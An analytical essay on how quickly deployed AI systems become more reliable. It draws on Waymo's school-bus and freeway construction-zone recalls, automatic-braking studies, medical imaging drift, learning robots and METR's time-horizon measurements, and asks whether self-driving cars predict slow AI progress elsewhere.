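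Waymo drove many more miles after the update than before it, so most of the incidents could have come after the update even if the rate per mile fell. The fleet covered about 28 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 70 million from then until the end of March. If 40% of the incidents fell in the first period and 60% in the second, the rate per mile would have dropped by 40%. That would still be a poor result for a repair that was supposed to stop the behaviour. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

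This history suggests that a learned system is harder to repair than the speed of its updates implies. Engineers could quickly change the car's priorities, but that doesn't guarantee that it will recognise a bus with active signals in every position, lighting condition and traffic situation. Engineers can only test the new version on many encounters and estimate how often it still fails.

### New roads bring new hazards

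Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The construction-zone fault appeared in its record five months later, though its cars had dealt with roadworks on city streets for years. This is another example of the long tail, but Waymo reached a new part of it by changing where it drove as well as by driving more miles.

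NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of incidents in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped freeway service the next day.

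The second repair was more thorough. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

The problem recurred in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame. California's ban followed on 11 November, and Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other states. By 20 November, it had filed a new recall and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual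 traffic control*.

Waymo and the California DMV disagree about whether the autumn incidents were the old fault. Waymo filed them as a separate defect, which it says arises in unusual circumstances. The DMV treats them as a recurrence, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes it as saying that they came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Separating the defects makes sense for engineers if the causes differ, but the DMV's definition is surely better for a road worker behind the cones. It is also better for measuring progress, because otherwise a company could report every fault as repaired while its cars kept entering closed lanes for new reasons.

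A company can also respond to a new hazard by shrinking the domain in which its cars operate. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that, as an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This did not make the software better at stopping for deep water. Such a restriction is sensible, but it reduces failures by avoiding hard situations, so an analyst shouldn't count it as reliability growth. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

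### Repairs that cause other errors

The school-bus fault began with a change to prediction that Waymo presumably expected to be an improvement. Such a change can affect behavior it wasn't meant to affect, because planning uses predictions in nearly every decision. Tests on old cases catch a regression only if they include the situation in which it occurs, here a car that waits for a school bus and then decides that it is in the way.

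Zoox recalled 270 robotaxis in May 2025 after one in Las Vegas wrongly predicted another car's movement and collided with it.

Releasing a version to a few cars first is another safeguard, but it is weak against rare faults. Waymo's 12 citations in about 28 million miles amount to one every 2.3 million. If 5% of the fleet had tried the August release for two weeks, those cars would have driven about 240,000 miles, with only a 10% chance of a citation. The company's own monitoring can find violations that the police miss, which improves the odds of detection, but a trial that small would probably still have found none.

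Some repairs also involve a trade-off. A car that slows whenever it suspects roadworks will sometimes slow on an open freeway, where the driver behind doesn't expect it. Front-to-rear crashes already make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Too much caution about construction zones could add to them, and the added crashes would appear in different statistics from the repair's benefits.

### One fault in every car

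Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same situation, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. The 13 construction-zone events of April and May happened on only three days, with five cars involved on one day and seven on another.

Such clusters make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. If the 13 events were independent, the count would vary by about 28% by chance. If there were really only three independent events, each repeated by several cars, it would vary by about 58%.

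A fault shared across a fleet can also disrupt a city. When a fire cut the power in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a secondary source, reports that Waymo had to shut down the service, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Cars that stall at the same time also compete for the same human help. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide, which is plenty on an ordinary day but few if hundreds of cars need advice at once.

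An operator can also stop its whole fleet at once. Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, because any of the others might have done the same. Waymo has suspended freeway driving for the same reason, on a smaller scale.

A single repair reaches every car, whereas a city would have to retrain or fine its human drivers one by one. Waymo installed the school-bus update across 3,067 cars in 12 days and the construction-zone update across 3,871 cars in 13 days. No owner had to bring in a car or accept an update. The gate repair took seven weeks to spread, which is still quick for a whole population of drivers.

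Installation is usually the short part of a repair, though. The gate fault lasted two years because the software wasn't ready. Faster installation also spreads new errors faster, since the school-bus fault reached most of the fleet through the same update channel.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

Koopman, a safety specialist, says that aggregate safety dashboards understate cases like these. Waymo replies that its injury rates include all crashes, whatever the cause, so they already count any harm from software faults.

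Waymo's reply is right about harm that has occurred. The company's rates even include injuries that had nothing to do with its software. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed reports of 45 crashes from February to August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 24 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo. In three, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist or scooter rider, and in one, a wheel came off. The self-driving software was arguably at fault in only a handful.

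That review is good evidence that the software rarely causes serious crashes. It also supports Koopman's point, because when other people's errors cause most of the serious crashes, the total hardly changes when one software fault appears or disappears. The known gate collisions injured nobody, and Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes. All three faults could have continued for years without raising the injury rate.

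Driving into closed freeway lanes could still be dangerous. If one in every 100 such events seriously injured a worker, the 24 known events of 2026 would have carried an expected 0.24 serious injuries. That is a considerable added risk compared with Waymo's published record, which contains only three crashes with a serious injury or death, yet by far the most likely result would be no serious injury. The real probability might be much higher or lower than 1%. A crash count can't show this risk until somebody has been hurt, so a list of known faults should accompany the safety page.

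### How to measure the speed of repair

The time from a fault's first appearance to its repair, as calculated from the table, depends heavily on when the repair is considered complete. The school-bus repair took 56 days if it ended when the last car received the update. It may have taken about six months if it ended with the last citation, which came no later than March 2026 according to Waymo's statement. The construction-zone repair took 79 days if it ended when the last car received the update. If the autumn incidents count as the same fault, that repair was still unfinished after more than seven months.

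A useful measure of repair time would count a fault as repaired only when the failure rate had demonstrably fallen. Showing this requires counting encounters with the hazard, not miles. If a fleet wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, an updated version needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate has fallen to less than a tenth of the old one takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably estimate how many stopped buses they meet, but it publishes no such figure.

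The count of failures must also come from the same source before and after the repair. Waymo knew of 12 citations, while the school district in Austin alone had documented 19 violations by late November 2025. People look for a fault more once it has been in the news, so outside reports may rise even as the cars improve. Regular checks of the fleet's own recordings would give a more consistent count, if an independent body could inspect them.

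Outsiders would also need to know which software version each car was running on each day. A week after the school-bus update reached the whole fleet, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, was still asking Waymo whether it had developed a fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

An analyst who averages only completed repairs leaves out the faults that are hardest to fix and makes the company look faster than it is. *Survival analysis* avoids this by including unfinished repairs, counting each open fault as lasting at least as long as it has been open. Analysts also need to measure how often new versions break things that used to work, because a developer can fix every fault within a month and still fall behind if each release introduces two more.

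## Rates of improvement in automatic braking, medical imaging and robots

Waymo owns its robotaxis and has updated all of them in about two weeks. Carmakers sell their cars, and researchers who study driver assistance often know only what equipment a car had when it left the factory, so they measure progress by comparing model years. The best record of this kind is for automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead.

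### Measuring automatic braking without mileage

The main source is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and the federal regulator, NHTSA. Nine carmakers, which together had over 80% of US sales in 2023, supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched 7.7 million of these vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states between 2016 and 2023.

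The data don't include mileage, so PARTS used *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates exposure from a type of crash that the equipment shouldn't affect, in this case being hit from behind. If cars with automatic braking are hit from behind as often as other cars but run into the vehicle ahead half as often, the system has presumably prevented half of those crashes.

| Cars | Hit the vehicle ahead | Were hit from behind |
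|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 |
| Without automatic braking | 467,649 | 618,350 |

The calculation compares the ratio of the two crash types in each group:

(115,248 / 364,432) / (467,649 / 618,350) = 0.316 / 0.756 = 0.42

This would mean 58% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. PARTS gives a smaller reduction of 49% (interval 48% to 50%) because it corrects for differences in drivers, roads, weather and vehicles.

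The method also assumes that automatic braking doesn't make a car more likely to be hit from behind. If sudden braking raised that risk by 5%, the equipped cars would seem to have driven more than they did, and the true reduction would be about 46%. PARTS cites a separate comparison based on mileage to support its choice.

### How fast the remaining crashes fell

Automatic braking reduced crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The crashes it did not prevent, which can be compared with a failure rate, fell from 54 to 48 out of every 100 that would have happened without it, a relative fall of 11%.

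PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives more precise figures and separates the crashes by severity. The last three columns show these figures as a rate of progress, based on the six years between the midpoints of the two periods.

| Severity of crash | Reduction, 2015–17 cars | Reduction, 2021–23 cars | Fall in remaining crashes | Fall per year | Years to halve |
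|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5% | 51.6% | 11% | 2.0% | 35 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 49.1% | 58.5% | 18% | 3.3% | 20 |
| Serious injury or death | 36.1% | 44.3% | 13% | 2.3% | 30 |

The change is statistically significant for all crashes but not for serious injuries and deaths. For moderate or worse injuries, the report describes the change as insignificant in its results but significant in its discussion. Its summary also gives the improvement for all crashes as 44% to 53%, but the figures in the table match those in the earlier study.

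Injury crashes may have fallen faster because a system can reduce the harm from a crash it fails to prevent. If it slows the car from 40 mph to 15 mph before impact, the crash still counts in the first row of the table, but it may no longer count in the second.

A gap of six years is probably a little too long. Few of the earliest cars had automatic braking, and the newest have been on the road too briefly to have many crashes, so cars from around 2017 and 2021 influence the results most. With a five-year gap, remaining crashes of all severities would fall by 2.3% a year and halve in 29 years.

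By comparison, the rate of major collisions in Teslas using FSD, corrected for road type, fell by 29% in a year, which would halve it in about two years. But automatic braking acts only in the last moments before a collision, so it cannot prevent some crashes. If it could never prevent 30 of the original 100, the preventable crashes that remain would have fallen from 24.5 to 18.4, or by 25%. That is 4.7% a year, more than twice the rate in the table but still much slower than Tesla's.

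### What changed besides the software

These figures can't show how much learned models improved. PARTS suggests several possible causes of the improvement, including better technology, better calibration and wider use of the more capable systems. It had no data to distinguish cars with only a camera from those that also had radar.

Wider use of better systems could explain the whole gain. Suppose one system prevents 40% of crashes and another prevents 55%. If 40% of equipped cars have the better one, the average is 46%. If its share rises to 80%, the average is 52%, even though neither system has improved. There is some evidence that systems differ, since PARTS found that automatic braking prevented fewer crashes in models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests. But PARTS publishes no results for individual carmakers, so outsiders can't check whether the mix of systems changed.

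The correction for newer cars is also weak. Newer cars crash less for reasons unrelated to automatic braking, and almost all cars built since 2020 have it, so few unequipped cars are left for comparison. PARTS therefore measured the trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019 and assumed that it continued. The 2021–23 cars are on average three years past 2019. If other improvements had reduced their crashes into vehicles ahead by an extra 4% a year beyond the assumed trend, the gain from automatic braking would disappear. That would be a large error, but the published confidence intervals don't allow for any error in this assumption.

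PARTS also didn't know whether a driver had switched the system off. If drivers of newer cars leave it on more often, perhaps because it gives fewer false alarms, the measured reduction would grow even if the system braked no better.

The spread of automatic braking is also easy to mistake for improvement in the technology, because national crash totals can fall quickly as more cars have it, even if it improves slowly. If the share of cars with automatic braking rose from 20% to 80%, and it always prevented 49% of their crashes into the vehicle ahead, those crashes would fall by 33% across all cars. If the share stayed at 80% and the proportion prevented rose from 46% to 52%, they would fall by only 8%.

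### One braking system in two versions

Following a single product avoids the problem of a changing mix. *Effect of Subaru EyeSight on pedestrian-related bodily injury liability claim frequencies* compared insurance claims for cars with and without EyeSight, a camera-based system that includes automatic braking. Claims of the kind that usually follow from hitting a pedestrian were 33% less frequent with the first generation of the system and 41% less frequent with the second. The frequency of the remaining claims therefore fell by 12% from the first generation to the second.

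The second generation arrived two years after the first on the Legacy and Outback and three years after on the Forester, so the fall was about 4% to 6% a year. The study describes the two results as similar and the larger second figure as only promising. Its estimates for individual models ranged from 18% to 57%, a much wider spread than the difference between generations.

Even here, the cameras changed as well as the software. IIHS's *Subaru crash avoidance system cuts pedestrian crashes* reports that the first generation had black-and-white cameras, while the second had colour cameras that could detect objects farther away and over a wider area. The new cameras gave the perception software more information, so the claims data measure the whole product.

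### Why pedestrian results don't form a trend

Estimates of how well automatic braking protects pedestrians vary widely. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites a 2022 IIHS finding of 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The PARTS study of January 2025 found 9% fewer. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI, 2026) found 35% fewer pedestrian injury crashes in General Motors cars from model years 2020 to 2024.

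These figures probably differ because the studies measured different things, not because the technology got much worse and then recovered, as the order of publication might suggest. PARTS combined data from nine carmakers and counted cyclists and people on scooters as well as pedestrians. UMTRI studied newer cars from one company and estimated the effect on cyclists separately.

PARTS found a larger reduction for cars from 2020 to 2023 than for older ones, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The pedestrian analysis included only 4,168 crashes of equipped cars, compared with 115,248 in the analysis of crashes into vehicles ahead, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Axios reports that braking for pedestrians at night had improved by 2025 in tests by the motoring organisation AAA, though results varied widely between models.

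The studies' results are much closer for rear-end crashes. UMTRI found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 57%, close to the 58.5% reduction for the newest cars in PARTS. General Motors supplied data for both studies, so the results aren't fully independent.

PARTS found no significant improvement in lane-keeping systems. Systems that steer the car back into its lane reduced single-car run-off-road crashes by only about 5%. Drivers often turn lane-keeping off, which may hide both its benefit and any improvement.

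### How a fixed medical model can get worse

A model that stays the same after deployment can still make more errors if the world around it changes, which engineers call *performance decay*. In automatic braking, it might appear as a smaller reduction in crashes in later years. PARTS detected no such difference, but later crashes also involved newer cars with better systems, which could have hidden a decline in the older ones.

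Programs that read medical images are more likely to become less accurate over time because hospitals replace their scanners and their mix of patients changes. Suppose a program scores each scan and flags those above a threshold, which include 90% of scans that show a disease and 10% of those that don't. The hospital then buys a scanner that produces smoother images, and all scores fall by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the program now finds only 78% of cases, so it misses more than twice as many as before. It also flags only about 4% of healthy patients. Doctors would see fewer false alarms and might conclude the program had improved.

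A change in the mix of patients can affect a program's measured performance, just as a change in driving mix can affect a robotaxi's. For example, a program that finds 95% of large tumours and 70% of small ones will find 90% overall if 20% of tumours are small. If a screening campaign brings people in earlier, so that 60% of tumours are small, it will find 80%. The share of missed tumours has doubled, although the program is as good as before at finding each kind.

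Retesting the program on its original test scans can't reveal either problem, because an unchanged model will always give the same results on them. A hospital has to check the program on recent scans with a reliable diagnosis. This is difficult for missed cases, because a patient whose scan the program flags will probably have further tests, while one whose disease it misses may go undiagnosed for months or years. The latest error rate will therefore look too low until those patients are diagnosed.

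The check also needs many scans. If 1 in 200 patients has the disease and the program misses 10% of cases, it misses one case per 2,000 scans. By the formula used earlier for crashes, a hospital would need about 98,000 scans in each period for an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved the misses, and about 49,000 to detect that it had doubled them.

Comparing software versions should be easier in medical imaging than on the road. A hospital can run an old and a new version on the same recent scans, which removes any difference in patients or scanners. Two versions of a robotaxi can't drive through identical real traffic, because each car's actions affect what other road users do.

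However, this comparison measures the program alone. A doctor who trusts the program too much may miss cases they would once have caught, so researchers also have to track the diagnoses doctors make with its help to find out whether patients benefit.

### Robots that learn from their own work

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 is a robot model retrained on its own working experience. Improvement in such a model should take far less time to measure than improvement in a robotaxi. If a box-folding robot fails 5% of the time, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 980 attempts before retraining and 980 after. At two minutes per attempt, that is 33 hours of work in each period. For a robotaxi fleet with Waymo's injury rate, detecting a halving takes 73 million miles in each period.

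The estimate assumes that attempts are independent. If one badly printed batch of cardboard causes dozens of failures in an afternoon, the test needs more attempts and more batches.

A robot trained for a week on one kind of box may become very reliable with that kind but no better with others. For a fair comparison, testers would give the old and new versions the same mixture of boxes, including kinds that neither has handled, and set the time limit in advance. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the tasks and count the failures.

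A faster robot can complete more boxes even if it fails more often. A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and fails at 10% of them completes 54 boxes. If a new version makes 100 attempts an hour and fails at 15%, it completes 85, or 57% more. A warehouse might prefer the faster robot if a failure means a crumpled box, but not if a worker has to stop and clear a jam. Developers should therefore report output, failure rate and how often people have to help.

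A single comparison before and after retraining also provides little evidence of how fast robots improve in use. The first round of retraining may remove the easiest errors, so later rounds may improve performance much less. Estimating a rate would require repeated measurements at the same workplaces, with a record of any new grippers, cameras or tasks.

### Comparing the rates

The calculations for medical image readers and robots are worked examples, so the table gives no rate for either.

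| System | Failure counted | Period | Change in remaining failures | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, nine carmakers | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Model years 2015–17 to 2021–23 | −11%, or about 2% a year | PARTS, from police reports and carmakers' data |
| Subaru EyeSight | Pedestrian-related injury claims | First to second generation, 2–3 years | −12%, or 4–6% a year; may be chance | Insurance claims |
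| Pedestrian braking | Injury crashes with people outside vehicles | Model years 2015–19 to 2020–23 | No significant change | PARTS |
| Lane keeping | Single-car crashes off the road | Model years 2015–19 to 2020–23 | No significant change | PARTS |
| Medical image readers | Missed disease, false alarms | – | No estimate | – |
| Working robots | Failed attempts, human help | – | No estimate | – |

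How often a company releases a new version probably explains part of the gap between automatic braking and FSD. Tesla sends customers several releases a year. Subaru took five years to move from the second generation of EyeSight to the third on the Forester, and eight years on the Legacy. After the third generation went on sale, researchers still had to wait for enough crashes to study. IIHS's *Subaru’s bicyclist detection shows positive results* says it was too soon to study how well that version worked on real roads.

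Errors are also easier to detect in some of these systems than in others. A robot's camera can usually show within seconds whether a box is folded. If automatic braking reacts late and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash and perhaps no record of the error. A missed tumour may not be found until a year later, at a different hospital.

Developers can experiment less freely when failures can hurt people. A robot can drop a thousand shirts in practice without hurting anyone, but engineers can't let cars hit pedestrians to learn when to brake. Making the system brake more readily can also cause rear-end crashes. Medical programs face a similar trade-off between missed disease and unnecessary tests.

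For these reasons, robots doing repetitive tasks where failures have minor consequences should improve fastest, and automatic braking and medical programs more slowly. The braking and FSD figures fit that explanation, but two kinds of product are too few to separate the effects of frequent releases, quick feedback and failures with minor consequences. The two also differ in how much room they had to improve. Early versions of automatic braking prevented nearly half of the relevant crashes, and many of the remaining crashes may be impossible for any system to prevent if it acts only at the last moment.

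## What the driving record says about progress in other AI capabilities

Driving and programming share no type of failure, so comparing their rates of progress requires a common unit. METR uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put Tesla's FSD on the same scale as a range of existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

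FSD's horizon had doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in programming, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Over five years, a horizon would grow by a factor of about 8 at FSD's pace, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it doubled every four months.

Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser than for software and reasoning tasks, but they grew at similar rates. METR found no area in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

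### From miles to hours

METR took the average distance between disengagements from the volunteer tracker, left out versions with few miles, and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. An hour of driving without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task.

Suppose a car averages 340 miles between disengagements, half of them in cities and half on highways. Its average time between failures, M, is

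170/30 + 170/60 = 8.5 hours

If the failure rate is constant, the car drives for t hours without a failure with probability e^(−t/M). The horizon at a success rate p is therefore

t = −M × ln p

At 50%, this gives 8.5 × 0.693 = 5.9 hours. The same car has much shorter horizons at higher success rates.

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 hours |
| 80% | 1.9 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |
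| 99.9% | 31 seconds |

This car would complete about 96% of 20-minute commutes without a takeover, so someone who commutes both ways would have to take over about once every 13 days. To raise that to 99.9%, the car would have to average 333 hours, or about 13,000 miles, between disengagements. That is another 5.3 doublings, which would take almost nine years at FSD's pace and less than two years at one doubling every four months.

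### What the comparison leaves out

METR warns that the figures for Tesla's FSD may be too favourable because drivers may use it only in conditions they know it can handle. METR thinks a bigger problem is that it measured Tesla instead of Waymo, which is probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary data.

Even with Waymo's data, the result would depend on what counts as a failure. At METR's city speed, Waymo's 50% horizon would be under five hours if every remote-assistance request counted, about 160 days of non-stop driving if only reported collisions counted, and almost four years if only injury crashes counted.

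Driving was also the only area where METR used real-world results. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. People may tend to create benchmarks in areas where progress is about to speed up. Some of the difference between 20 months and four could therefore arise because driving was measured on roads and the other areas on benchmarks.

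A long drive may not be a long task in METR's sense. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task has to be a single piece of work that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. By that standard, a six-hour drive looks more like a few hundred short drives in a row, because the sixth hour is usually no harder than the first. A longer horizon in driving means fewer errors at the same job, while in software it means the system can do harder jobs.

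The 20-month figure is also old. The tracker's later figures, though flawed, imply a doubling every five to nine months, which is close to the range for software.

### The software trend in 2026

The estimated rate of progress in software has also risen. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

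Estimates of time horizons have become very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite are still too hard for the newest models, so the limit of their ability is hard to locate. People have completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR uses estimated times for the rest. When it added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, METR warned that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

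The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

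Doublings may still not be equal steps. Fithian (2026) says in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can read the size of an improvement directly from a chart. Measuring failures per mile avoids part of this problem, because halving the rate of injury crashes means the same thing at any starting rate.

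METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

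### What happens at 99%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that no data exist for 95% or 99%. In response to similar questions, METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly.

That is plausible, but testing it would be hard. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes on varied tasks of the same length. METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. A few broken tasks would also ruin the measurement, because even a perfect system would appear to fail them.

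The available data are consistent with a wide range of forecasts. METR fits a *logistic curve*, in which the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. In its cross-domain study, that factor averages about 1.8. The next table compares this curve with a constant failure rate for a system whose 50% horizon is 16 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve |
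|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds |

The two formulas agree exactly at 50% and differ by a factor of four at 99.9%. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a constant failure rate suits a task made of many steps that must all succeed. He later concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot determine how the risk changes during a task, and that researchers need to run the same tasks repeatedly. It also cites a preprint in which the choice of formula hardly affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

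### The argument from driving to slow progress

People who expect AI to change work slowly often cite self-driving cars. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Impressive demonstrations of self-driving came many years before useful products.
2. Rare failures caused most of the delay.
3. Other valuable work needs similar reliability.
4. AI will therefore take many years to do that work too.

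Karpathy made a careful version of this argument in an October 2025 interview. He noted that demonstrations of self-driving go back to the 1980s, and that he had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014. He expects a long gap between demonstration and product wherever failure has serious consequences. He counts software that people depend on among these cases, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, but says that failure is less serious in many other kinds of work.

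A bolder version of the argument is that driving is a test of AI in general. Most adults learn to drive, so systems close to human-level ability at everything should be able to learn it too. Companies have had billions of dollars, enormous amounts of data and strong incentives, and still haven't produced a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. On this view, if deep learning struggles with driving, it will struggle with other complicated work in the real world.

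Another argument, based on human reliability, is that models seem to have a very long way to go. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only about one decision in 10 billion leads to a death. Even very good models fail far more often than that on ordinary benchmarks.

### Did rare failures cause the delay?

The gap between demonstration and product is well documented. Karpathy's demonstration ride came about six years before the first driverless miles in Waymo's public record, and 12 years before the company had 4,000 cars.

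Rare failures, like those with school buses and closed freeway lanes, were part of the reason. General Motors eventually gave up on robotaxis after the crash that made Cruise withdraw its fleet.

But the delay also had other causes. Some of the methods today's cars rely on, such as transformers, didn't exist in 2014. Developers in other fields can use these methods from the start. Robotaxi companies also had to buy cars and sensors, map cities and obtain permits, none of which a software company needs to do before releasing a new model.

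A driving model must also run on a computer inside the car and respond within a fraction of a second, whereas a programming agent can use a data centre and spend several more minutes on a difficult step. This may explain some of the difference in pace, though a sceptic can reply that a developer could put much more powerful computers in a few test cars. If that were enough to solve driving, the developer would have a strong commercial reason to show it.

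The argument from human reliability compares fatal crashes with a model's benchmark errors, but the two are too different to compare. Most bad decisions on the road don't kill anyone, and a benchmark error is closer to a missed mirror check than to a fatal crash. If we count crashed vehicles instead of deaths, human drivers fail roughly 300 times as often, or about once in 30 million decisions. That rate assumes 100 decisions per mile, which is a guess.

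Learned systems can also reach this level. At 100 decisions per mile, Waymo has an injury crash about once in 150 million decisions, compared with about once in 27 million for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo relies on detailed maps, a limited operating domain and remote assistance, so the result doesn't refute the bolder version of the argument, which is about driving anywhere. But it does show that people can build a very reliable service around individually unreliable models.

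### Which work needs a car's reliability?

The weakest premise is that other work needs to be about as reliable as driving. A steering error takes effect at once, but a person can check a draft contract or a piece of code before anyone uses it.

Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the person has to redo every failed attempt from the beginning, the average human time per task is

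c + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time whenever the time needed to check its work (c) is less than its success rate (p) times the time a person would need to do the task (T). According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves in October 2026. At that rate, a half-hour check would reduce the average human time on a three-hour task to 2.1 hours, a saving of almost 30%. A two-hour check would raise it to 3.6 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent.

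In supervised driving, c equals T, because the driver has to watch for the whole trip. By this measure, the car saves no time until it is safe enough to drive without supervision, though it may make driving safer or less tiring before then. An unreliable programming agent can be worth money years before anyone would let it work unchecked, while a robotaxi company gets most of the benefit only once its cars can drive unsupervised. This is probably the most important economic difference between programming agents and self-driving cars.

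Checking is not always quick, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they had expected to be faster. A later METR study with newer agents suggested a speedup but could not establish its size.

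Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. In that case, a system with a 50% success rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. METR found that on tasks of about the length of its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds, and someone would still need a way to recognise the successful attempts.

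### Agents that nobody checks

Driving is a better comparison for agents that act on their own, such as a program that makes payments or changes a live computer system, because a person may not see a mistake until it has done damage.

Long tasks also give an agent many chances to fail. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the example of 20 steps at 95% each, which all succeed only 36% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, an agent would have to succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time.

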